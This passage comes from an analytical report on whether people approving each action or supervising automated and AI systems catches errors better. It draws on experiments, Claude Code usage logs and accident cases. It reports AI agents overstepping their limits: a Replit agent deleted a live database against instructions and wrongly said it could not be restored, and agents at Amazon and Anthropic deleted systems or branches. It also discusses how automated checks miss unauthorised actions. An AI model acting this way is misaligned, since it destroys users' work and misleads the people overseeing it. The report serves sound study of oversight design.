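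The 13.6% figure is below the 27% at which approval became worthwhile in the payment example. It does not apply directly to payment clerks, whose job is to compare each transfer with an invoice. But a company that has never tested its approvers can no longer safely assume that they catch most errors.

### Whether a person improves on the AI's decisions

Reviewers can overturn correct decisions as well as stop errors. A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone covered 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding people tended to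 make the results worse when the AI was better.

Suppose software decides 1,000 loan applications and gets 900 right. An officer corrects 40 of the 100 errors but overturns 60 of the correct decisions. The bank now gets 880 right, so her review has made its decisions less accurate even though she caught 40% of the software's errors.

The review could still be worthwhile if the errors the reviewer corrects cost more than those she adds, so an organisation can't use average accuracy alone to decide whether it needs oversight.

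The experiments in that meta-analysis date from 2020 to 2023, and AI has improved a great deal since. This probably makes the unfavourable case more common, since the AI will be better than reviewers at more tasks. Errors also become rarer, so reviewers get less practice in spotting them.

Wrong advice can mislead even very experienced professionals, though less often than inexperienced ones. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms (X-ray images of the breast) with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. Inexperienced radiologists classified about 80% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were about 82% and 46%.

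Training in the use of AI doesn't remove the problem either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose with advice from ChatGPT. All had completed 20 hours of training, including how to evaluate such advice critically. Doctors who received sound advice scored 85% on average, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73%. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the training reduced the effect of the errors.

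### When AI decides how many people look

The MASAI trial tested a different division of work on real patients in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each screening mammogram. The trial randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to this double reading or to a system in which AI first scored each scan's risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In both groups, radiologists decided whether to call a woman back for more tests.

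Screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, compared with 5.0 in the standard group. The share of women called back needlessly was almost the same, at 1.5% and 1.4%, and radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do in the AI group.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that screening is better, because some of them might never have harmed the patient. The trial therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group. The difference could be due to chance, but the results are good evidence that reading most scans only once didn't lead to many more missed cancers.

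MASAI is much stronger evidence about professional work than a laboratory test because the radiologists were responsible for real patients. It does not show that they could have stopped reading the low-risk scans, since a person still looked at every image and made the decision. The AI only determined how much human attention each scan received. A payment company could copy this by having one clerk check ordinary transfers and two check those its software scored as risky.

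However, radiologists in the AI group also saw the risk score, and the software marked suspicious areas on higher-risk scans. They may have found more cancers because of these marks, because of the way the system divided the work, or both. A company that copied only the division of work might not get the same benefit. The results also depend on a good risk score. If the software gave convincing forgeries a low score, they would get less attention than if two clerks checked everything.

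### Time, caseload and independent information

Time has the clearest support among the conditions that help people catch errors. Time pressure made Olson and Sarter's pilots worse at detecting conflicts. Other research that Olson reviews helps explain this, as it found that people in a hurry use less of the available information, or use it more superficially, and tend to stick to one strategy. These findings favour approval when an action can wait, but much less so if the approver's queue is so long that she has to rush anyway.

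A smaller caseload probably helps too. The fall in detection from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's study fits the idea that each routine approval makes the next one less careful, although the testers who saw many prompts may have differed from the rest. If the effect is real, a company could improve detection by sending its approver 20 risky actions a day instead of 200 mixed ones. But a shorter list wouldn't be enough on its own, because the testers missed more than four in five dangerous commands even early in a session.

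Reviewers also need information independent of the software's conclusion, in a form they can use. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the screen that would have revealed an error still missed it, because the screen was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. In another, pilots often followed risky routes from a planning aid that did not account for where bad weather was heading, a flaw they could not have seen by looking only at the proposed route.

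An organisation can make people form their own view before they see the software's advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that made people decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it or ask for it. In an experiment with 199 participants, these designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explaining the AI's reasoning did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, which suggests that staff will look for ways around them.

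These results are hard to apply to trained staff in real jobs, partly because planted errors are usually much more common than real ones. Olson and Sarter's pilots met a conflict in every descent, and one group in the trial of doctors received bad advice in half of its cases. In the payment example, one transfer in 500 is harmful. People who have just seen several errors may look harder for the next one, so the experiments could overstate the share of errors the same people would catch at work.

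People with real responsibility could catch more errors than participants in experiments, or fewer. A nurse or a pilot knows that a missed error may kill someone, and a professional can recognise problems that a student wouldn't. But a laboratory session of an hour or two can't reproduce years of doing the same task, or the pressures staff face at work. The Polish employment advisers had real responsibility for jobseekers, and some of their managers discouraged them from overriding the algorithm.

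A company can get more relevant evidence by running an experiment on its own staff. It could randomly assign payments to approval or supervision, plant harmless test errors in both groups, and record how many errors people catch and how much of the money they could still have recovered. If approvers catch 60% and supervisors 20%, fewer than 30 planted errors in each group would probably be enough to detect the difference. If the rates are 60% and 50%, the company would need nearly 400 in each group. Few departments could plant that many without their staff noticing and becoming more alert.

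## Records of deployed systems and surveys of organisations

Unlike in the experiments, nobody in real work has marked in advance which actions are wrong. Logs still record people's actions, whereas surveys and interviews record only people's own accounts of what they do.

### How Claude Code's users answer permission requests

Claude Code, the coding agent from the experiment with 1,053 testers, has unusually detailed public records. By default, it used to ask permission before every file change and command. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that users approved 97% of these requests. Anthropic's earlier article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the figure at 93%.

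A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of all requests. A user who rejected 3% of requests at random would have a lower approval rate, 97%, but would stop only 3% of the dangerous ones.

Anthropic suspects that many users approve Claude Code's requests by reflex, partly on the evidence that they treat plans differently. When Claude Code presents a plan before starting a task, users reject it 39% of the time. The comparison is flawed, though, because a user may reject a safe plan if she would rather do the job another way. A request to run a routine test gives her much less to disagree with.

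Still, the figures suggest that people give plans more thought than single commands. A company could therefore ask its staff to approve plans, but a plan doesn't specify every action an agent will take. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent misinterpreted an instruction and deleted remote branches, which are separate lines of work on a shared copy of the code. An engineer who approves a plan to "clean up old branches" might expect it to affect only the branches on her own computer.

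According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any program. A company may therefore require approval for every action while its programmers approve only a few.

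Permission settings can also mislead users. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which examined five commercial agents in May and June of that year, reports that Claude and OpenAI's Codex asked for approval by default but also appeared to use automated reviewers. In one test, Claude created an email draft without asking, although the researchers had selected "Needs approval". A draft is easy to delete, but the user had no way of knowing that software was making some decisions for them. In ChatGPT's agent mode, the researchers couldn't set any permissions for the remote browser, so users could not approve or refuse its actions.

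### Harm in sessions already flagged for review

Anthropic also compared real sessions under manual approval with sessions under auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most approval requests. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged, and only from accounts whose owners had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm counted as serious if it was at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

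Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions under manual approval and 2.4% of those under auto mode. These percentages don't give the risk of harm in an ordinary session, because the flagged sessions are a selected sample. The invented figures below show how the same gap could appear even if both modes were equally safe.

| | Manual approval | Automated check |
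|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Sessions with serious unintended harm | 60 | 60 |
| Sessions flagged for review | 950 | 2,500 |
| Harmful sessions as a share of flagged ones | 6.3% | 2.4% |

In this example the safety software flags every harmful session, but it also flags many more harmless ones under auto mode. That could happen if the software flagged sessions in which the check had blocked something. Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions the software flagged in each mode, so readers can't rule this out. The bias could also run the other way and understate a real advantage of the check.

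Users also chose their own mode. A programmer who works on a live database may keep manual approval because her work is dangerous, and her sessions would then contain more serious harm even if approval helped. Some harmful actions in manual sessions may have run without anyone reviewing them, because many users had written rules that skipped the approval request.

The grading is also uncertain, because a model has to infer from a transcript whether a user asked for an action. Anthropic doesn't say how often people agreed with the model's classifications or whether the model could identify which mode a session had used. To establish whether the mode affects harm, the company would need to assign users to the two modes at random and compare harm across all their sessions, with graders who didn't know the mode.

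The earlier Anthropic article reports that the check on its employees' work wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless actions among 10,000 real ones, so an agent that takes 250 harmless actions would be wrongly blocked about once. The check also missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the employee had authorised. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The 52 cases include only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged later, so they leave out any that nobody noticed.

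In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. A careful human approver has an advantage here, because she knows what she meant. Anthropic concedes that switching to the check is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews each action carefully.

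### How experienced users move from approving to interrupting

Users can stop approving an agent's actions and still oversee it by interrupting it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among those with about 750 sessions. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to about 9%, where a turn is the stretch of work between a user's instruction and the point where the agent stops.

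Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The figures fit that interpretation, but interruptions may have risen partly because users switched off approval requests. A user who approves each step can stop the agent by refusing a request. Without those requests, she can stop it only by interrupting, so she would interrupt more often even if she paid no more attention than before. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks. Users who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

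The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes the rise in interruptions as slight. Even experienced users leave the agent alone in 91% of turns. This may not be neglect, since half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds and a user can wait for the result. The longest turns are more worrying, because about one in 1,000 lasts over 40 minutes, and Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display effectively for only half an hour.

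An interruption rate also doesn't measure how reliably users catch problems. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to give missing technical context or corrections (32%). In another 17% of cases, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some interruptions surely prevented damage, but the figures don't show how many, or how often users failed to interrupt when they should have.

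The same study covered agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. It found signs of human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. Only 0.8% of actions, such as sending an email to a customer, appeared irreversible. A model made these estimates from the context of single actions. In tests it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true figures for involvement are probably lower.

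Researchers outside Anthropic have also begun to collect records. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) analysed almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish their logs. About 69% of the sessions were from Claude Code. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, close to Anthropic's figure for new users, but in about 46% of turns they corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after it had finished.

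The two sources differ on whether the agent asks for clarification more often than users interrupt it. Anthropic found that Claude Code did, but in the public logs it asked in only about 3% of turns, less often than users interrupted. The programmers in those logs work on open-source projects and chose to share their sessions, so they may not be typical. Still, the difference is a reason not to rely on an agent to detect when it needs a person.

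Reviewing work afterwards suits programming because a user can usually discard bad code before it does any harm. Baumann and colleagues found that only 59% of the code the agents produced ended up in the versions users saved. In the earlier cost formula, r is close to 1 for such code, since a late correction still prevents nearly all of the loss. The payment company can't rely on later review in this way, because its clerk can't cancel a transfer after the bank has sent it. Anthropic also warns that supervision may develop more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

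Even in programming, frequent corrections don't guarantee that dangerous errors get caught. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the saved code. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in this code, compared with 0.15 where people and agents wrote the code together and 0.12 where people wrote all of it. Users pushed back about equally often in all three cases. The projects may have differed in other ways, so the agent didn't necessarily cause the difference. But the figures suggest that users corrected visible problems, such as a missing feature, more reliably than hidden weaknesses.

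### Software that questions radiologists in German breast screening

Medicine has records of a different arrangement, in which a person decides and software flags possible errors. In Germany's breast screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram independently. In the PRAIM study, Eisemann and colleagues (2025) followed 463,094 women screened at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. The AI software marked scans it classified as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan unsuspicious but the software classified it as highly suspicious, an alert showed the radiologist the suspicious area and prompted a second look.

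Screening found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when at least one radiologist used the software and 5.7 when neither did. After adjustment, the detection rate was 17.6% higher with the software. Slightly fewer women were called back for more tests with the software, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3, so more recalls don't explain the higher detection rate.

PRAIM was observational, unlike the MASAI trial, which assigned women at random. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the software. The researchers adjusted for which radiologists read the scans and for the software's rating of how suspicious each scan was, but other differences between the groups could remain. The study also had no results yet for cancers diagnosed between screenings, so it can't show how many cancers the radiologists and the software both missed.

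PRAIM is useful to organisations because it describes a way to keep approval while relying less on one person's attention. A payment company could have its clerk judge each invoice first, with the software alerting her only if she is about to approve one it has classified as forged. This would take more of her time than clicking through the software's proposals, and if the warning system were poor, she could learn to dismiss the alerts.

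### What financial firms and practitioners say about their oversight

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority surveyed nearly 120 financial firms about AI in 2024. The firms reported that 55% of their AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% were fully autonomous. In some of the others, the software decided most cases and referred critical or unclear ones to a person.

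The 2% figure is easy to misread because it is a share of uses, not of decisions. A bank might have 49 tools that help its staff write reports and one that screens a million card payments a day without human involvement. It would report that 2% of its uses were autonomous, even though that one tool made nearly all the decisions. The firms also classified their own systems, and the survey predates the recent spread of AI agents.

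Interviews give more of the reasoning behind such answers. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, researchers in Sweden, Italy and the United States interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, from fields including telecoms, banking, defence and aviation. They chose participants for variety and experience, so the results can't show how common a practice is.

Many of the practitioners expected to move from approval to supervision as their confidence grew, but an organisation can use the word "confidence" loosely. A consultant on underwater vehicles described engineers who gave a vehicle more autonomy without repeating the controlled tests. In a trial, the $5 million vehicle went off course after the third obstacle and set off its emergency stop. An architect who works on driver assistance said the industry lacked the methods to show that such systems were trustworthy.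 Organisations that relax approval because of a good impression may do so before they have measured how often the software fails.

Organisations may also relax approval requirements because they can't keep up with the reviews. Practitioners at software companies said that the amount of AI output to check was growing faster than people's capacity to check it. A company in that position could describe its move to supervision as a sign of trust when the real reason is a shortage of reviewers.

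In the TechTarget trade article *Human-in-the-loop shouldn't rubber-stamp decisions*, the technology company Cognizant says that people must approve its internal agents' transactions on criteria such as law, regulation and ethics. It is introducing more supervision as it comes to trust the agents' decisions, and in some cases a second agent decides when to involve a person. Dan Leiva, an AI adviser, says in the same article that companies often don't give reviewers the authority to object. He argues that nobody will press the stop button if they are penalised for it.

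TechTarget also cites a survey by the consultancy Deloitte in which 74% of companies planned to deploy AI agents within two years, while 21% of respondents said they had a mature way of governing them. Each respondent decided what "mature" meant, and Deloitte sells advice on the subject. The gap is plausible, but the survey doesn't show whether the 21% oversee their agents any better than the rest.

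### What human oversight costs

Figures on the cost of oversight are scarce. According to The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, McKinsey found that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent. The AI model's processing made up another 20 to 25%. The article is an opinion piece by an executive at MongoDB, a database company. It doesn't identify the McKinsey report or the bank, or specify what counted as oversight, so the figure is hard to check.

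Even if the figure is right, human oversight can account for a large share of the cost without costing much. If each customer query cost 40p to handle and 29p of that paid for human oversight, the share would be about 72%, but the bank might still save a lot compared with having an employee spend ten minutes on every query. As AI models become cheaper, the human share will rise even if the bank spends no more on people. The percentage also leaves out the losses that reviewers prevent.

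The records from Claude Code measure the benefit of fewer approvals by output. Anthropic says that among business customers who had adopted auto mode, people using it completed about 25% more proposed code changes. Programmers who adopt a new mode early may already have been more productive, so auto mode may not have caused the whole difference. Some of the human work also moves to a later stage. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages by themselves, and engineers then review the finished changes. If 25% more changes arrive and the number of reviewers stays the same, each change gets a fifth less review time.

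### Whether risk, law or convenience drove the choice

The records and interviews contain several cases in which an organisation gave a reason for its choice.

| Organisation | Arrangement | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Defence company | A person is responsible for lethal decisions | National law |
| Retail bank | Approval for all AI systems | Company policy |
| Cognizant | Approval on set criteria, with more supervision over time | Law and ethics for approval, growing trust for supervision |
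| Anthropic (Claude Code) | Automated check by default | Fewer interruptions and better results in safety tests |
| Gusto, a Claude Code customer | Automated check | Staff tired of requests and bypassing them |

Law has the clearest influence on the choice between approval and supervision. But the defence practitioner in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* expected his country's law to change quickly in an active conflict, so even a firm legal limit may change when the circumstances behind it do.

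Risk tolerance is harder to find in these accounts. The retail bank came closest to stating one. Its representative acknowledged that mandatory approval limited what the bank gained from AI, and said the bank had deliberately accepted this to lower its risk. But neither the paper nor the accounts from Cognizant and Claude Code's customers give a figure for the loss an organisation would accept. An organisation can be cautious without ever having set such a limit, and outsiders then have no limit against which to judge its oversight.

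Criticality affects mainly the details of a design. In auto mode, Claude Code can edit files inside a project without a check because, as Anthropic explains, users can review those edits through version control, which keeps earlier versions. The check applies to actions such as running commands or changing files elsewhere, unless a narrower rule already allows them. This sorts actions sensibly by reversibility, but Anthropic also advises users to review high-stakes changes personally, which leaves them to spot those changes while the agent is working.

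Convenience played a large part in the change of default. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which announced the automated check, explained that with constant approvals, users couldn't "kick off a large task and walk away". The constant requests were also part of the safety argument, because many users had already switched them off. These users had no review before the check, so it almost certainly made their work safer. For the careful minority, the case for switching rests much more on saved time.

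The timing of the change suggests some regard for customers' own rules. Anthropic made auto mode the default on individual and Team plans from 14 August 2026. It left the choice to Enterprise customers and those who use Claude Code through cloud services, to give their administrators time to review the change, but planned to switch them too within about a month. On 22 October it announced the same default for most of its other apps, again starting with individual and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before switching their plans. Large businesses thus got more notice, but Anthropic doesn't say that their work called for a different form of oversight.

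A dated record would be better evidence of how much cost mattered than stated reasons, which can't settle the question because few organisations would announce that they had stopped reviewing decisions to save money. If a company's board set a limit on losses in January and its managers dropped approval in June, after tests showed that losses would stay below the limit, risk tolerance would be a credible explanation. Cost would be a more likely explanation if the managers dropped approval without new tests in the month the company cut the review team's budget.

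## Accident and incident reports

Accident investigators can question the people involved and obtain internal records, so their reports often show who chose a form of oversight, why, and how much time the person on duty had to act.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in American shares, lost over $460 million because of a fault in the program that sent its orders to stock exchanges. The main account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying most of its findings.

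The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them out until it had traded the right number of shares. In late July a technician installed a new version but missed one of the eight servers. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter that stopped the old code once an order was filled, and had not retested the code. The new version reused a setting that had once switched the old code on, so orders with that setting activated the old code on the eighth server, which kept trading long after it had filled them.

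In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares short.

Knight relied on supervision. Its main risk monitor showed positions only after the trades had gone through, raised no alerts, and didn't display the limits, so staff had to know them. It also fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Technicians looked for the fault while the program went on trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new version from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old code there too. Knight had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the program from the market.

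Knight doesn't seem to have weighed supervision against an automatic limit. When the market access rule took effect in 2011, Knight's staff mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. The staff didn't consider what would happen if this program malfunctioned.

Human approval would have helped when Knight installed the software. The SEC found that a simple second check of the installation could have averted the event. Approving the customers' orders later would not have prevented the loss, because all 212 were genuine and a clerk would have had no reason to refuse them. Nor could anyone have approved the trades individually, at 1,500 a second.

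An automatic limit would have contained the loss even without that check. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where many of the unwanted shares collected, but had not connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. If Knight's positions grew at a steady rate, they passed $2 million in about a second and $100 million in about 40 seconds.

Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls, including automatic pre-trade limits on the firm's capital. It had missed a chance to improve its controls in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that problem without checking whether its other systems could send erroneous orders.

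### The Uber test car in Tempe

The Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 was also under supervision. Software drove the car, and an operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), shows that the design depended heavily on her.

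Uber's software detected the pedestrian, who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. With each change it disregarded her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would walk into the car's path. It detected an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for one second at that point, to avoid braking violently for false alarms, and it did not alert the operator during that second. The alert sounded 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph.

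The car, a Volvo, had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo thought the two systems were incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three, though Volvo assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

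Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car, one to watch the road and one to record events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to one person. Uber told investigators that a new tablet had made recording simpler, and that having one person per car let it run more test cars.

The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before the impact and up again about 1 second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. When a police officer later drove the car slowly towards a colleague at the site, the colleague was visible from 637 feet, almost ten seconds away at 45 mph, but the officer knew that someone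 would be there.

The NTSB gave the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's weak oversight of its operators as a contributing cause. She had completed the same route 73 times with the software driving, and Bainbridge thought people could not stay attentive during this kind of uneventful monitoring. Uber had a camera pointed at her, but managers checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone had reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had ever checked hers.

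Requiring the operator's approval for each manoeuvre would not have saved the pedestrian. Approval doesn't protect anyone from a system that fails to act, and the software kept driving without proposing any way to avoid her until 1.5 seconds before impact. It then planned to steer around her, too late for an approval request to help.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and lowered the maximum speed from 45 mph to 25. It left Volvo's braking on and removed the one-second delay. A new camera system sounded a chime and notified a supervisor when the person at the wheel looked away for several seconds. Uber kept human supervision but stopped treating the person at the wheel as the main defence in an emergency. It reported no increase in false alarms at the lower speed, which suggests that it could have tested safely without the delay, at least at 25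 mph.

### The Patriot batteries in 2003

American Patriot batteries, which defend troops against missiles and aircraft, shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 during the 2003 war in Iraq, killing three airmen. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, called the Patriot's way of operating "largely automatic" and found that its crews had learned to trust the software.

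That approach was suited to a heavy missile attack, but in 30 days the batteries faced only nine enemy missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken attacks in 41,000 sorties is an error rate of about 1 in 20,000. However, *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), an Army study of how people work with the system, counts only 11 engagements by American batteries, and two of those targets, or 18%, were friendly. When real threats are this rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of the alarms false.

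The Tornado case was closer to approval than the phrase "largely automatic" suggests. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot software classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and the Patriot crew then launched the interceptor themselves. The Tornado should have answered an electronic signal that identifies friendly aircraft, but its equipment had a fault that its airmen didn't know about. The Patriot crew had followed their rules for self-defence.

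The British inquiry found that the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited. Hawley puts the time at less than ten seconds, though the two figures may measure different parts of the engagement. A crew might contact another unit in a minute, but in ten seconds they can do little except accept or reject what the screen shows. Waiting was also dangerous, because a real anti-radiation missile would have hit the crew.

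The crew had little independent information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they contacted headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio. They also lacked the codes for a second, simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. Their training had covered general types of threat but not focused on Iraq's actual weapons or on recognising false alarms.

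Hawley describes how the Patriot moved gradually from manual control to supervision over 25 years, as the Army added automation to deal with harder threats. No single person chose supervision. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but the crews' training didn't include this information. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes an Army briefing which said that some of the skills operators needed to keep track of aircraft "have atrophied" after 12 years of training focused on ballistic missiles.

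The Defense Science Board recommended more operator oversight and control, supported by new software, displays and training. The Army changed the software and tested a new coordination centre intended to give commanders a wider view. Yet Hawley, whose team evaluated the test, reports that friendly-fire errors like those in Iraq were still far too frequent. He blames much of this on poor training, which had again focused on completing exercises rather than on what the crews could do.

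The British inquiry also criticised the software's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile because they covered every such weapon in the world, rather than only the threat known to exist in Iraq. Narrower criteria might have protected the Tornado without requiring more of the crew, though at the risk of missing a weapon that nobody knew Iraq had.

### Cigna's claim reviews and Michigan's fraud system

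Approval failed at Cigna, an American health insurer, for reasons other than speed or danger. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that Cigna's software compared patients' diagnoses with the tests and treatments on their bills, and flagged claims that didn't match its list. Company doctors then signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

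At that speed, all 300,000 reviews took about 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would have taken 15,000 hours, enough to occupy about 47 doctors full time for the two months. Many states required a doctor's review before an insurer refused a claim on medical grounds, so Cigna had a legal reason to keep the doctors in the process. It also had a financial reason to make their reviews as short as possible.

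Cigna disputed the report's conclusions. It said that the process helped it pay doctors faster and that nobody went without care, because patients had already received the treatment. Patients could still be left with the bill. Patients sued, and California later passed SB 1120, which regulates insurers' use of AI.

If Cigna had used supervision instead, with the software refusing claims by itself while a doctor monitored a list, patients would have received much the same letters. The doctors' approval made the refusals look like medical judgments, although it involved little medical judgment.

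Michigan's unemployment agency removed human decisions from fraud cases altogether. From October 2013 its software checked claimants' records against information from employers and sent questionnaires to people it flagged for discrepancies. It often treated a missing reply as evidence of fraud, though many questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped using. The state could then demand the benefits back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, and take money from wages and tax refunds.

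A later state review of about 22,000 of these automatic determinations found that 93% were wrong. In August 2015, almost two years after it started, the agency had stopped issuing fraud determinations without human review. The determinations were not urgent, since recovering a wrongly paid benefit could wait several weeks while an official read the file.

Adding an official would have helped, but perhaps not enough. When the state widened its review, it found errors in 85% of about 40,000 fully automatic determinations and in 44% of about 22,600 in which a person took some part. The cases that reached a person may already have been different, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors the officials caught. But a 44% error rate in fraud findings is still very bad. An official who starts with a fraud flag from the software and an unanswered questionnaire has little evidence that could clear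 the claimant.

### Changes of oversight after AI agents caused damage

In July 2025 a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who was trying it out. Lemkin had told the agent not to change anything without his permission. He believed that the agent needed his approval to act, but nothing in the software enforced his instruction. Lemkin later restored the data, although the agent had told him that this was impossible.

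Replit's chief executive apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change their code. The separation protects users even when they aren't paying attention, and the planning mode gives careful users a chance to approve the work before the agent changes any code.

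Amazon responded to an incident in December 2025 by adding an approval step. According to the Financial Times, engineers at its cloud business had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes to a system, and the agent decided to delete and recreate it. This interrupted a tool that customers in one region of China use to track their costs for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access permissions and said the same thing could have happened with any tool or with a person typing the commands. It then required a colleague's review for access to live systems.

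Amazon has a commercial interest in clearing its product, but its explanation and the newspaper's are compatible. The agent selected a destructive action, and the engineer's permissions allowed it to carry that action out. Both companies changed the controls between the agent and the live system, which is more reliable than instructing the agent to be careful.

### Whether the other model would have prevented the harm

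| Case | Oversight in force | Time for a person to act | Would the other model have helped? | What might have mattered more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Supervision | Seconds before the losses became large | No, the customers' orders were genuine | An automatic limit, or a second check of the installation |
| Uber in Tempe | Supervision | Several seconds for an attentive operator | No, the software proposed nothing in time | Automatic braking |
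| Patriot and the Tornado | The crew fired on the software's classification | Under ten seconds or about a minute | Unlikely, the crew already made the decision | Narrower criteria and independent information |
| Cigna | Approval in name | Days or weeks | No, the refusals would have gone out anyway | Enough time to read each claim |
| Michigan | None before the determination | Weeks | Approval would probably have helped | Evidence from the claimant |
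| Replit | Approval that nothing enforced | As long as the user wanted | Supervision would have been too late | No access to the live database |
| Amazon | An agent with broad permissions | Long enough for a colleague to review the change | Approval might have helped | Narrower permissions |

Switching between approval and supervision would clearly have helped in only a few of these cases. The case for approval is strongest in Michigan and at Amazon, where nobody had to act quickly. Cigna already used approval and it achieved little, so having time for a review helps only if the reviewer uses it.

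For Knight, Replit and Amazon, a limit on what the software could do looks more valuable than either approval or supervision. A limit doesn't require anyone's attention when something goes wrong, and it works against faults that nobody has foreseen. Knight could have decided that it couldn't afford $6 billion of unplanned positions without predicting that old code would start running on one server.

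Limits work less well when stopping is dangerous. A Patriot system barred from firing at anything resembling an aircraft might let a real missile through. Uber's one-second delay was also a limit, meant to prevent needless braking, and it used up most of the time left before the crash. A company therefore has to consider what happens when its limit blocks the right action. For Knight, a wrongly triggered limit would have meant losing a morning's business, which was small compared with the $460 million it lost.

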